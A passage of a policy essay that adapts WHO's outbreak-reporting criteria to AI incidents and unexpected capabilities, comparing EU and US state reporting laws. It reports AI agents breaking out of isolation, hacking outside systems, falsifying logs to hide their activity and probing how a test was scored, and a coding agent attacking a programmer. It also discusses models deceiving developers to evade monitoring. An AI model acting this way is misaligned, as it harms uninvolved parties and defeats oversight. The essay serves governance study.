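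South Africa reported the variant to WHO on 24 November. No one yet knew whether it made people sicker, so the answer on seriousness was based on its potential to make vaccines less effective. The other three questions were easier to answer because so many changes at once were unexpected, the variant had already crossed a border, and other countries had restricted flights from South Africa over an earlier variant. These facts would have met the test on their own, although COVID-19 was already an international emergency and a new form of it could be seen as only an update.

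None of the three explanations for silence applies here, except during the roughly two weeks between the earliest known samples and their sequencing. South Africa told WHO on 24 November and the public on 25 November. That evening Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States announced restrictions the next day. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November and asked governments not to rush into travel bans.

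President Cyril Ramaphosa called on other countries to lift the bans, and South Africa's foreign ministry compared them to a punishment for detecting the variant quickly. The Netherlands then found Omicron in samples it had taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report, so the variant was already in Europe when European governments closed their airports to southern Africa. Britain lifted its ban after about three weeks and the United States at the end of December.

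Omicron is much better evidence than Wuhan that a state can suffer for reporting, because the restrictions on South Africa came within two days, before anyone knew how dangerous the variant was. Mexico's experience in 2009 was similar but less clear. Other governments may have learned to keep quiet, which would fit the worries about WHO's use of information reported in the 2019 survey, but there is no count of outbreaks that states concealed because of what happened to South Africa. In the Americas, at least, national authorities were the first to report a higher share of events in 2023 and 2024 than in 2017.

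### Two outbreaks in May 2026

South African laboratories were again the first to identify the cause of an international outbreak in 2026, when passengers and crew on a ship fell ill with hantavirus, an infection that people usually catch from rodents. PHM (2026), a People's Health Movement briefing on that year's World Health Assembly, reports 11 cases and three deaths. It was the United Kingdom that notified WHO. In a speech transcribed in Rev's *World Health Assembly in Geneva*, the Director-General thanked Britain for notifying "WHO and all countries through the IHR". Spain helped with the response, and the Netherlands took in people evacuated from the ship.

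Deaths on a ship whose passengers were going home to different countries would easily have met the test's criteria for seriousness and risk of international spread. The outbreak was also easier to report than Omicron. A state would have gained very little by keeping quiet, because the outbreak was on a ship, with no region for other countries to cut off, and several governments already knew about it.

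The other outbreak was Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The Director-General declared an international emergency on 17 May, two days before the Emergency Committee met, which according to PHM no Director-General had done before. The Congo had 30 confirmed cases, and Uganda had two, both in people who had travelled from the Congo. The briefing also mentions more than 500 suspected cases and 130 suspected deaths, apparently from the same outbreak.

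If those figures are for Ebola, the virus had probably been spreading for some time before laboratories confirmed it. Ebola is on the always-assessed list, and a confirmed outbreak would almost always get at least two yes answers, so officials are unlikely to have misjudged whether it met the threshold. Late detection is a more likely explanation, because fighting in the affected province of Ituri had driven more than 100,000 people from their homes. This is an inference from the size of the outbreak and the conditions in Ituri, and ruling out concealment would require a dated record of what local officials knew.

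## What AI developers must report now

Suppose an AI company is testing a new model for office work, and a tester notices that it can identify the author of an anonymous text from a few paragraphs. Nobody trained the model to do this, and nothing in the company's earlier tests or forecasts suggested that it could. This is a capability surprise, meaning an ability that the model's developer did not predict. If a government later uses the model to identify and arrest an anonymous critic, that is an incident, because the model's use has affected someone.

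A rule about incidents does not cover the tester's discovery, because nobody has been harmed yet. A rule that covered only surprising capabilities would miss harm from familiar ones. For example, fake sexual images of real people may hurt thousands when they spread on a social network, but AI's ability to make them is already well known. The IHR definition of an event covers both kinds of case, while AI reporting laws mostly cover only harm that has already occurred.

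### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The European Union and three American states have adopted reporting rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California was the first state to do so, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Springfield Business Journal reported that the governor of Illinois signed a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

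| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
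| Usual deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Must harm have occurred? | Usually | For three of the four triggers | For three of the four triggers | For three of the four triggers |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must report serious incidents, meaning those that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 contains a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants,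 which will take effect once the act's rules for those systems apply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets the deadlines in days for general-purpose models. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must send a first report within two days if their model has disrupted critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died, and fifteen days for most other harms. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Such breaches include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief needs to run a copy. A stolen model may not have hurt anyone yet, so this requirement is close to a pre-harm trigger, a reporting condition that applies before anyone has shown any damage.

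The code deals with abilities more directly in its rules on model reports. A developer that has signed the code must give the AI Office a report on each new model around the time of its release, including the results of its risk assessments. These always cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and the developer must also look for other risks. It must update the report if its case for the model's safety has become materially weaker. The tester's discovery could reach the AI Office through such an update if the developer regards it as a systemic risk, but the code does not require the update within a day or two.

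The three American laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. A developer must report if:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

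A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

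The ability to identify anonymous authors meets none of the triggers and probably would not count as a catastrophic risk. If the tester had instead found that the model could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, that danger would be on the list of catastrophic risks. The discovery would still not be a critical safety incident, because nobody had used the model to make one.

Only the trigger about deception can apply without any harm. It covers what a model has done, so it could include a surprising behaviour but not an ability the model has yet to use. It also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, where a careful developer is most likely to see it. This exclusion makes sense because, without it, the companies that tested most thoroughly would send the most reports, and a company could have less to report by testing less.

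The gap is odd because lawmakers had new abilities in mind. The California Legislature found that incident reports help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and threaten the public. New York's law contains nearly the same sentence. But both laws require a report mainly after someone has been hurt, by which time the ability may have existed for months.

### Other ways a government might find out

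All three states also require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. If a company assessed the nerve agent ability in January, the state might hear of it in April. In California the developer can specify another "reasonable schedule", while in New York the state's office has to agree to any change.

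A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If it discovers a dangerous ability after the release, this duty does not require another summary until it releases the next such model. People might therefore be misusing the ability before the public learns of the danger.

Reports can also come from employees. California protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. An employee may therefore be free to report a discovery that the company has no duty to report as an incident.

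New York and Illinois improved on California's deadline. Both give developers 72 hours to report from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot easily delay its report by keeping an investigation open, as the health ministry did with the dockworkers' blood samples. In all three states, developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

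Unlike the IHR, these laws carry penalties. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, and the other two states can fine one up to $3 million for repeated violations. Smaller developers that have trained a sufficiently powerful model must also report incidents, but the penalty sections do not cover them. Much as the IHR keep a government's notification confidential, the states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. They plan to publish only anonymised summaries.

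California requires an annual review of which models and developers its law should cover, but the review need not consider whether the four triggers are right. New York's office can do more to correct a gap. Starting in 2028, it must use its annual reports to recommend any changes the law needs, and it may consider adding reporting requirements by regulation. That power might cover a duty to report unexpected abilities, but the office is not required to create one.

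### The dangers that companies name in advance

Developers had set their own capability thresholds before these laws. A threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

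The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. This promise applied before any harm occurred, but it was voluntary and covered only the dangers the policy named. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

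These thresholds work much like a list of diseases. Once a developer has named a danger, it can design tests and prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, and its staff have less to argue about when one does. But these tests can miss capabilities that the developer did not list. For example, a test for skill with pathogens will not show that a model can identify anonymous authors.

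Both companies planned for some dangers outside their main lists. OpenAI's "research categories" include a model's ability to copy itself and to hide its abilities during tests. The company studies these without giving them full thresholds, so they resemble the diseases that states must always assess. Anthropic similarly put cyber operations under investigation in its 2025 policy. OpenAI had gone further in its first framework, from December 2023, promising to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", or categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified.

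Such a promise is useful, but it leaves the company to decide what a discovery means. OpenAI requires, among other conditions, that a risk be measurable before it fully tracks the category, and there will seldom be a test ready for an ability that nobody expected. The states have made these frameworks more binding by requiring large developers to publish and follow them (in Illinois from 2028). But the laws require thresholds only for what they define as catastrophic risks, so a company can fully comply without looking for anything else.

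### Eight criteria and ten incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines when an AI incident should lead to international action. The researchers collected 27 possible considerations from AI laws and from reporting systems in health, finance, aviation and other fields. They reduced these to eight reporting criteria, which an assessor applies in order, and tried them out on real cases.

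| Criterion | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | If not, discard the incident |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of case, such as military use? | If so, discard it |
| 3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? | Escalate at once, with or without harm |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | If so, assess them together |
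| 5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale? | Levels 4 and 5 can lead to escalation |
| 6. Does containing it require international coordination? | Escalate if the harm is also at level 4 or 5 |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | A separate consideration in favour of escalation |
| 8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere? | Send an alert |

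An incident that the assessor escalates needs a coordinated international response, while an alert is only for sharing information or offering support. The logic of the third criterion comes from the diseases that states must always report to WHO. Gomez and colleagues describe one of these diseases as new influenza "with human transmission", but WHO's definition requires only one confirmed human infection.

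The team then worked through ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence was available and varying some of the facts to see when the result changed.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's programming tool for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of people without their consent | Escalate | Severity of the whole pattern |
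| Researchers easily entered an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severity of the whole pattern |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Sign of a wider risk |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
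| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funded campaigns of AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting damage |
| A Russian-linked network of websites planted false stories in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting damage |

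Gomez and colleagues conclude that the criteria worked reliably for single, severe incidents in which the AI's role was clear. This is a modest success, because they wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results themselves. Haustein's survey compared focal points' answers with those of a separate panel, but this trial had no independent list of right answers, so the researchers could not calculate the criteria's sensitivity or specificity. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

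Some of the results are also hard to reproduce from the printed criteria. The espionage case triggered immediate escalation, although it did not obviously involve a weapon of mass destruction, leaked weights or a loss of developer control. The sexual images and the psychological harm both scored only level 3 in each category of harm, and the scale had no way to add the categories together. The team escalated both anyway, based on its own sensible judgement that the combined harm was worse.

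The ricin case shows a sharper difference from Annex 2. The assessors discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Under Annex 2, an official assessing a cluster of unexplained deaths would treat the unknown cause as a reason to answer yes. This approach would be difficult to apply to AI, because almost any crime might have involved a chatbot. But if assessors must first decide whether AI was a cause, they will tend to discard cases early, when investigators know least.

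### Four ways to miss a case

The most useful part of the paper is probably its account of why current laws would miss incidents. Gomez and colleagues describe four patterns.

A law that requires proof of harm can leave a developer with nothing to report, even when it is the only company that could give a warning. The developer may see a user getting help with a weapon but never learn what the user did next. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado add that by the time anyone can confirm the harm, it may be too late to intervene. They would justify a trigger that applies before harm occurs when the time to act is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

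The enacted text of SB 53 supports this criticism more strongly than the paper does. Gomez and colleagues write that stolen weights count if the theft leads to death, bodily injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers. The definition that governs a developer's duty to report covers only death or bodily injury, so a theft that caused only financial loss would not meet this trigger. The paper is right that the deception trigger is the only one in SB 53 that does not depend on harm. However, the five-day rule for stolen weights in the EU's code is at least a partial exception to the paper's wider claim about current frameworks.

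**Judging each incident alone can understate the harm.** At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexual images an hour without the consent of the people in them. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but all of them together are far worse. EU rules require banks to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining related ones.

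**Some reporting thresholds are hard to apply or too high.** A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether someone has breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A number is easier to check, but it can be set too high. The paper gives California's 50 casualties and $1 billion as an example, but this overstates the problem, because those figures define a catastrophic risk. A developer must still report if it loses control of a model and one person is injured. California's law would probably still not cover the paper's example of a data breach that causes psychological harm to some of its 10,000 victims, because nobody suffered bodily injury.

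Psychological harm from chatbots is a lasting condition rather than an event, with no clear start date or single location. The paper cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI gave that percentage for possible psychosis or mania only, and a separate figure of 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning. Either number would satisfy a test for international spread every week, so a rule based on events would trigger constantly or never.

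For such conditions, Gomez and colleagues recommend a method from finance. Banks compare their fraud losses with a normal level and raise an alert when the losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would likewise report an abnormal rise in a harm rather than its mere presence. This method has the same weakness as the question of whether an outbreak is unusual, since both require knowing what is normal. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures about distressed or vulnerable users, but only in occasional studies that measure different things. Until developers agree on definitions and share data, each will choose its own baseline.

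Whatever the law requires, developers usually see the danger first and have little reason to report it. Governments are in the same position with outbreaks. But company data would not reveal every danger. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and Gomez and Machado note that some such campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems.

None of the ten incidents is a clear capability surprise. The coding agent comes closest, because few people expected a program to research a stranger and publicly attack him over rejected code. The paper says that internal tests may reveal a danger before release, but that escalation becomes a question only when the danger appears in real use. So even the paper's immediate trigger does not cover a tester's discovery that an unreleased model can help make a nerve agent.

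The researchers considered novelty as a criterion and dropped it, partly because it is "not independently sufficient" to justify escalation. The same is true of every question in Annex 2, where an unusual event still needs a yes to a second question. They also argue that the fourth criterion captures what matters about novelty, since it shows when an incident has no precedent. But under that criterion, an incident with no precedent is assessed on its own, and its novelty doesn't count toward reporting it.

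## Adapting the test to unexpected AI capabilities

Some proposed rules would cover a dangerous discovery before anyone is hurt. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests requiring American developers to report anything that undermines their own claims about a model's safety.

Before releasing a powerful model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not create unacceptable risks. The case might claim that the model cannot help someone without security training attack critical infrastructure, and cite test results as evidence. After release, an incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in the case. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could help contain the danger, investigate the model, and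 order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

Ortega draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, not on the health regulations. These rules also require reports before any harm occurs. In 2024, for example, a nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested an imminent meltdown.

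Ortega prefers this definition to the OECD's, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff on call at night may not know what could plausibly happen at a water treatment plant, but they can more easily check an event against a claim their company has already written down.

A company that makes fewer claims has less to report, which is the rule's weak point. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, including one that the list of risks is complete. The paper leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. The rule also covers only models that are already public. If a tester found that a model could help make a nerve agent a month after its release, the developer would have to report it by the next day, but the same finding before release would not require a report under this rule.

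*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) bases reports on capabilities instead of broken claims. It adapts a practice from software security, in which someone who finds a flaw privately tells the people who can fix it. Developers would set up procedures for outside researchers to report abilities that could be dangerous if misused, and build working relationships with defenders in government and other companies. A coordinator would handle the disclosures. This approach would suit the nerve agent discovery better than a rule about incidents, because the ability itself is the reason for the report.

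*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), a World Internet Conference report by a mainly Chinese group with some foreign members, uses the health regulations as a model. It cites IHR outbreak reporting as relevant experience for a system in which companies and research institutes would share standardised risk assessments. It also cites the Emergency Committee as a precedent for rapid joint action, such as halting the deployment of an AI model. These recommendations draw on the institutions around Annex 2 but not on its criteria. For cross-border reports on the capabilities of high-risk models, the report draws instead on nuclear verification and the convention on nuclear accidents.

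### The four questions, translated

The version of Annex 2 below is an illustration and does not come from any of these proposals. It keeps the two-of-four rule.

| Annex 2 criterion | Question about an AI capability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact | Could the capability cause serious harm? | Trials with and without the model, attacks on simulated systems, specialists' opinions |
| Unusual or unexpected | Does it exceed a forecast recorded beforehand, or fall outside all of them? | Dated forecasts and test results |
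| International spread | Could the danger soon reach other countries? | Release plans, foreign customers, security of the weights, how far behind other developers are |
| Travel or trade restrictions | Would other states restrict the model? | Earlier bans on similar models, questions from foreign officials |

The best evidence of how serious a capability is often comes from a trial in which some people attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Such a trial can take weeks, so the first answer will usually rely on specialists' opinions. Annex 2 also counts a country's need for outside help as a reason to answer yes, and this reason applies well to AI capabilities. A company may be unable to tell whether a model's advice about a weapon is correct without asking government scientists, which is a good reason to contact them early.

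To answer the second question, a developer has to write down its forecast before it sees the results. For each test, it could record a score that it believes the model has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Any higher score would then count as unexpected. An ability that no forecast mentioned would also count, just as an unknown cause makes an outbreak unusual.

A developer that runs many tests will exceed some of these limits by chance. If it runs 40 tests, its forecasts are accurate and the results are independent, the chance of at least one such surprise is

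1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%.

Nearly every new model would then get a yes. If each limit had a 0.1% chance of being exceeded, only about 4% would, but few forecasters can judge chances that small accurately. Real test results are also related, since a model that is unexpectedly good at one programming test will probably do well on others. It therefore makes sense to require a second yes before a surprising score becomes reportable.

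A capability can reach other countries in three main ways. Foreign customers can use the model over the internet, anyone can copy weights that the developer has released or a thief has stolen, and other developers can build something similar. The response depends on the route, because a company can switch off a customer's access within minutes but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Imitation is slower and harder to predict, because it depends on what competitors already know.

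This question has to be about the spread of the danger, not just the spread of the product. Almost every commercial model has foreign users, so if availability abroad were enough for a yes, any harmless surprise in a widely sold model would meet two criteria. Annex 2 avoids this problem because its question is about the spread of disease, which is harmful by definition.

Officials can sometimes answer the last question from experience. For example, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. But there is less reason to ask the question about AI. WHO wants early warning of trade bans partly so that it can tell governments when one is unjustified, and no organisation has a similar role for AI. The developer's own government may also restrict a model by limiting exports, whereas in an outbreak it is other countries that close their ports to the affected country's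 ships.

The tester's discovery that a model can identify anonymous writers would probably pass this test. Nobody had forecast this ability, and a government could use it to find and imprison critics. An official might object that the harm is not serious until someone shows how reliably the model works on real texts. The developer would then have only one yes, for unexpectedness, and a reason to measure the model's reliability soon.

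### What could go on a fixed list

The immediate triggers that Gomez and Machado describe are good candidates for a fixed list, with some changes so that they cover discoveries as well as incidents:

- a test shows that a model can give an untrained person substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction;
- someone steals the weights of a model with a dangerous capability;
- a model acts against outside computer systems without its developer's permission;
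- a model reaches the highest danger level in its developer's own safety framework.

Stolen weights come closest to a confirmed case of smallpox, because little is left to discuss once the company has established the theft. "Substantial help" is harder to recognise and would need something like WHO's case definitions to set out which trial results or expert findings count. The last entry is easy to check but depends on where each company sets its level. Like the entry for new influenza viruses, it would cover dangers nobody has seen yet, though only within the categories the company tracks.

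A second list could name capabilities that developers must always assess, such as cyberattacks, mass persuasion, automating AI research and hiding abilities during tests. Developers would have to answer the four questions for improvements in these areas and keep a record of the answers, but they would not have to report every improvement.

### Three cases from 2026

The table applies the translated questions to three well-known events. The answers are rough, and another assessor could reasonably change several of them.

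| Event | Serious | Unexpected | Spread | Restrictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview finishes a simulated network attack | Yes | Probably | Arguable | Yes | Report |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Report |
| GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumps | No | Arguable | No | No | Not reported at this stage |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a computer network. This is good evidence that the model could help cause serious damage, although a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with people defending it.

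Whether the result was unexpected depends on what Anthropic or the institute had forecast. Being the first model to finish a test is not enough, because forecasters may have expected a model to finish it that month. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute found that recent progress on its cyber tasks was above the earlier trend, which supports calling the result unexpected.

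Anthropic did not release the model generally, so few people abroad could use it at first, though other developers might catch up. On restrictions, the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing prompted discussions about an emergency channel. Annex 2 treats questions from foreign officials as a sign that restrictions are likely, and this reaction was stronger than that. The result would therefore be reportable even if someone disputed that it was surprising.

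A British institute had tested an American product, so the British government already knew. A report would have been useful for telling other governments. Britain would have been in much the same position as when it told WHO about the Qatari patient with MERS.

The Hugging Face case is the clearest of the three. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, announced that attackers had broken in. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* reports that there were nearly 700 agents and that they tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded from its own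 investigation that the agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about how a test was scored.

The agents were supposed to be isolated, so the break-in was unexpected, and it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. Agents that can reach one outside system can often reach others, in any country. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The break-in would also be on the fixed list, so OpenAI would not have needed to answer the questions.

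Under the time limits in the health regulations, OpenAI would have had two days to assess its discovery and one more to report it, making the deadline 23 July. But the attack had ended on 13 July, and its source was apparently unknown until 20 July. If the first criterion for reporting were that AI was a cause, Hugging Face would have had no reason to report the attack. A cybersecurity agency that receives reports of unexplained attacks could fill this gap by alerting the AI office to any that look unusual.

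ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles in which a system has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. The foundation later reported scores of about 30% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

The 62.7% score is far higher than March's, but whether it is a surprise after July's depends on the forecast. It would be higher than expected if scores followed a straight line through the first two, which gives about 40% in early September, and lower than expected if they doubled steadily, which gives 100% by then. Two scores are too few to tell which forecast is right, so a developer has to choose one before the test.

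The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its working memory. A forecast that does not specify the harness could therefore be right or almost 40 points off, depending on which harness's score is used.

The score is still not reportable, because solving puzzles does not hurt anyone and gives other states little reason to restrict the model. But it should prompt the developer to check whether dangerous abilities have improved too. For example, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. That finding would require a report under the illustrative list, regardless of the puzzle score.

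Three famous cases cannot show how accurate such a test would be, because everyone now knows how they turned out and only one is a plausible non-event. A fair trial would resemble the one Haustein and colleagues ran, with many assessors, an independent panel and a large share of unimportant discoveries.

### Can anything be surprising when progress is fast?

Critics could say that a rule about surprise needs a stable idea of what is normal, and AI does not have one. Everything is surprising when compared with last year's models. But developers who get used to rapid progress will stop being surprised, and a dangerous ability may seem as ordinary to them as mpox did in parts of the Congo. The World Internet Conference makes a related point that international rules take years to negotiate, while models change every month or even every week.

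A dated forecast avoids part of this problem because it does not assume that progress is slow. A company that expects a model's score to double can write that down, and only a larger rise would count as unexpected. The company can also improve its forecasts by comparing them with results.

The company could still protect itself by making a forecast that can't be wrong, such as a score between 0% and 100%. Regulators could treat a range that wide as no forecast and count any important new ability as unexpected. They could also ask for forecasts in advance and check whether about 5% of results exceed the limits that the company gave a 5% chance of being exceeded. If almost none do, the company is probably setting its limits too high.

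Even if these checks fail, an expected danger can be reportable. A model that everyone predicted would be able to attack power stations gets a no on surprise, but a yes on seriousness and probably on spread. Removing surprise from the test would therefore mainly lose cases that need a yes on surprise to reach the required two, such as a new ability that could plausibly cause harm but has not left the laboratory.

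### Does discretion invite silence?

A company has reasons to answer no, since a report could delay a product, worry investors or give a competitor an argument for stricter rules. Words such as "serious" are vague enough to allow that answer, and the dispute over Annex 2 suggests that vague wording reinforces whatever inclination an office already has.

The fixed list removes this discretion for the most alarming events. For other events, the law could require a developer to record its answers, the date and the evidence, even when it decides not to report. An inspector who later found the danger could then tell whether staff had misjudged or concealed it, which is very hard for outsiders to do with outbreaks. The law could also allow fines against the company, whereas WHO cannot fine a state.

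Penalties make honest reporting riskier, though, if a report is treated as a confession. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that under the EU's code of practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A rule about capabilities could do the same, and reserve its heaviest fines for companies that knew about a capability and didn't report it.

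These replies don't fully answer the objection. A company that tests less will find fewer surprises, and no rule can make it report an ability that nobody has looked for. Ortega leaves open how actively developers should search for incidents. The best answer is probably to require certain tests separately and to accept reports from outsiders, as WHO does when it follows up news from doctors and journalists.

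### Would a report give away secrets?

A report about a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it or reveal to competitors what a company has built. The risk of misuse is more serious than it is for most outbreaks, because reporting cases of a disease does not teach anyone how to cause it.

A first report can leave out most of the sensitive material. Ortega suggests a short form describing the events, their effects and what the developer has done in response. For the nerve agent discovery, the company could say what kind of weapon is involved, how strong the evidence is, who can use the model and what safeguards are in place. The report could omit the model's answers, the questions that produced them and the weights. A few specialists could examine those on the company's premises.

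The company could also approach the agency in confidence while it is still unsure, as states can approach WHO. But confidentiality has limits when the recipient is a rival state, because a competitor that learns an ability exists also learns that it is possible and worth pursuing, even if the report contains no technical detail. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, expects the survival of a US-China channel to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The objection is therefore weak against reports to a company's own government, but it is a good reason for that government to send less abroad and to start with what others need to protect themselves.

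### What if only a company knows?

Annex 2 assumes that a state can assess what happens in its territory. Article 6, as reprinted by the Council of the European Union, refers to "events occurring within its territory". But an unexpected AI capability may exist only on a company's computers, and officials cannot assess it until the company tells them about it.

Health ministries have a milder version of this problem, because they depend on reports from hospitals. Like a hospital, an AI developer could report to its own government, which would then tell other countries. The developer's report would be the weak step in this process, as the first report was in the melamine case.

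The two links could have different thresholds. A developer might tell its own government about any discovery with at least one yes, and the government might tell other countries only if it found at least two. Under the earlier illustration, with a one-in-five chance of a yes to each question, 59% of assessed events would reach the national office and 18% would reach other countries. It would then be harder for a company to avoid reporting a discovery by changing one answer to no, and officials would see the borderline cases.

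Governments would also need to check what the company told them. A health ministry can send its own doctors to a hospital, but few governments can test an advanced model properly. The agency in Ortega's proposal could demand documents and access to the model, but these would help only if the agency had staff able to use them.

It is also less clear in whose territory an AI event occurs. A developer may be in California, its computers in another country and the affected system in Australia. The simplest rule would make the developer's home government responsible for notifying and let any other government report what it finds, much as states tell WHO about imported cases.

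### Who could receive the reports?

Inside a country, the easiest choice to receive reports is an office that already handles AI incidents, such as the EU's AI Office or the agencies named in the American state laws. Legislators would have to expand its duties to cover unexpected capabilities. An institute that tests models would understand the reports better but may lack legal powers, so the two would need to work together.

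AI has no equivalent of WHO. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents. Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could develop protocols for cross-border incidents without waiting for a treaty. The World Internet Conference goes further and proposes a UN platform built around the same office, with a General Assembly mandate and some oversight powers.

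A UN office could reach every government, but it has no laboratory to check claims about a model. The international network of AI safety institutes, whose members have tested models together, has more of the technical skill but includes far fewer countries. Either would probably be a better home for a general reporting system than a private line between two rivals, though the private line is the option governments are building.

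The United States and China have been discussing such a line for some time. According to the Los Angeles Times, their first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly because the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. That November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The subject then lapsed until Mythos revived it.

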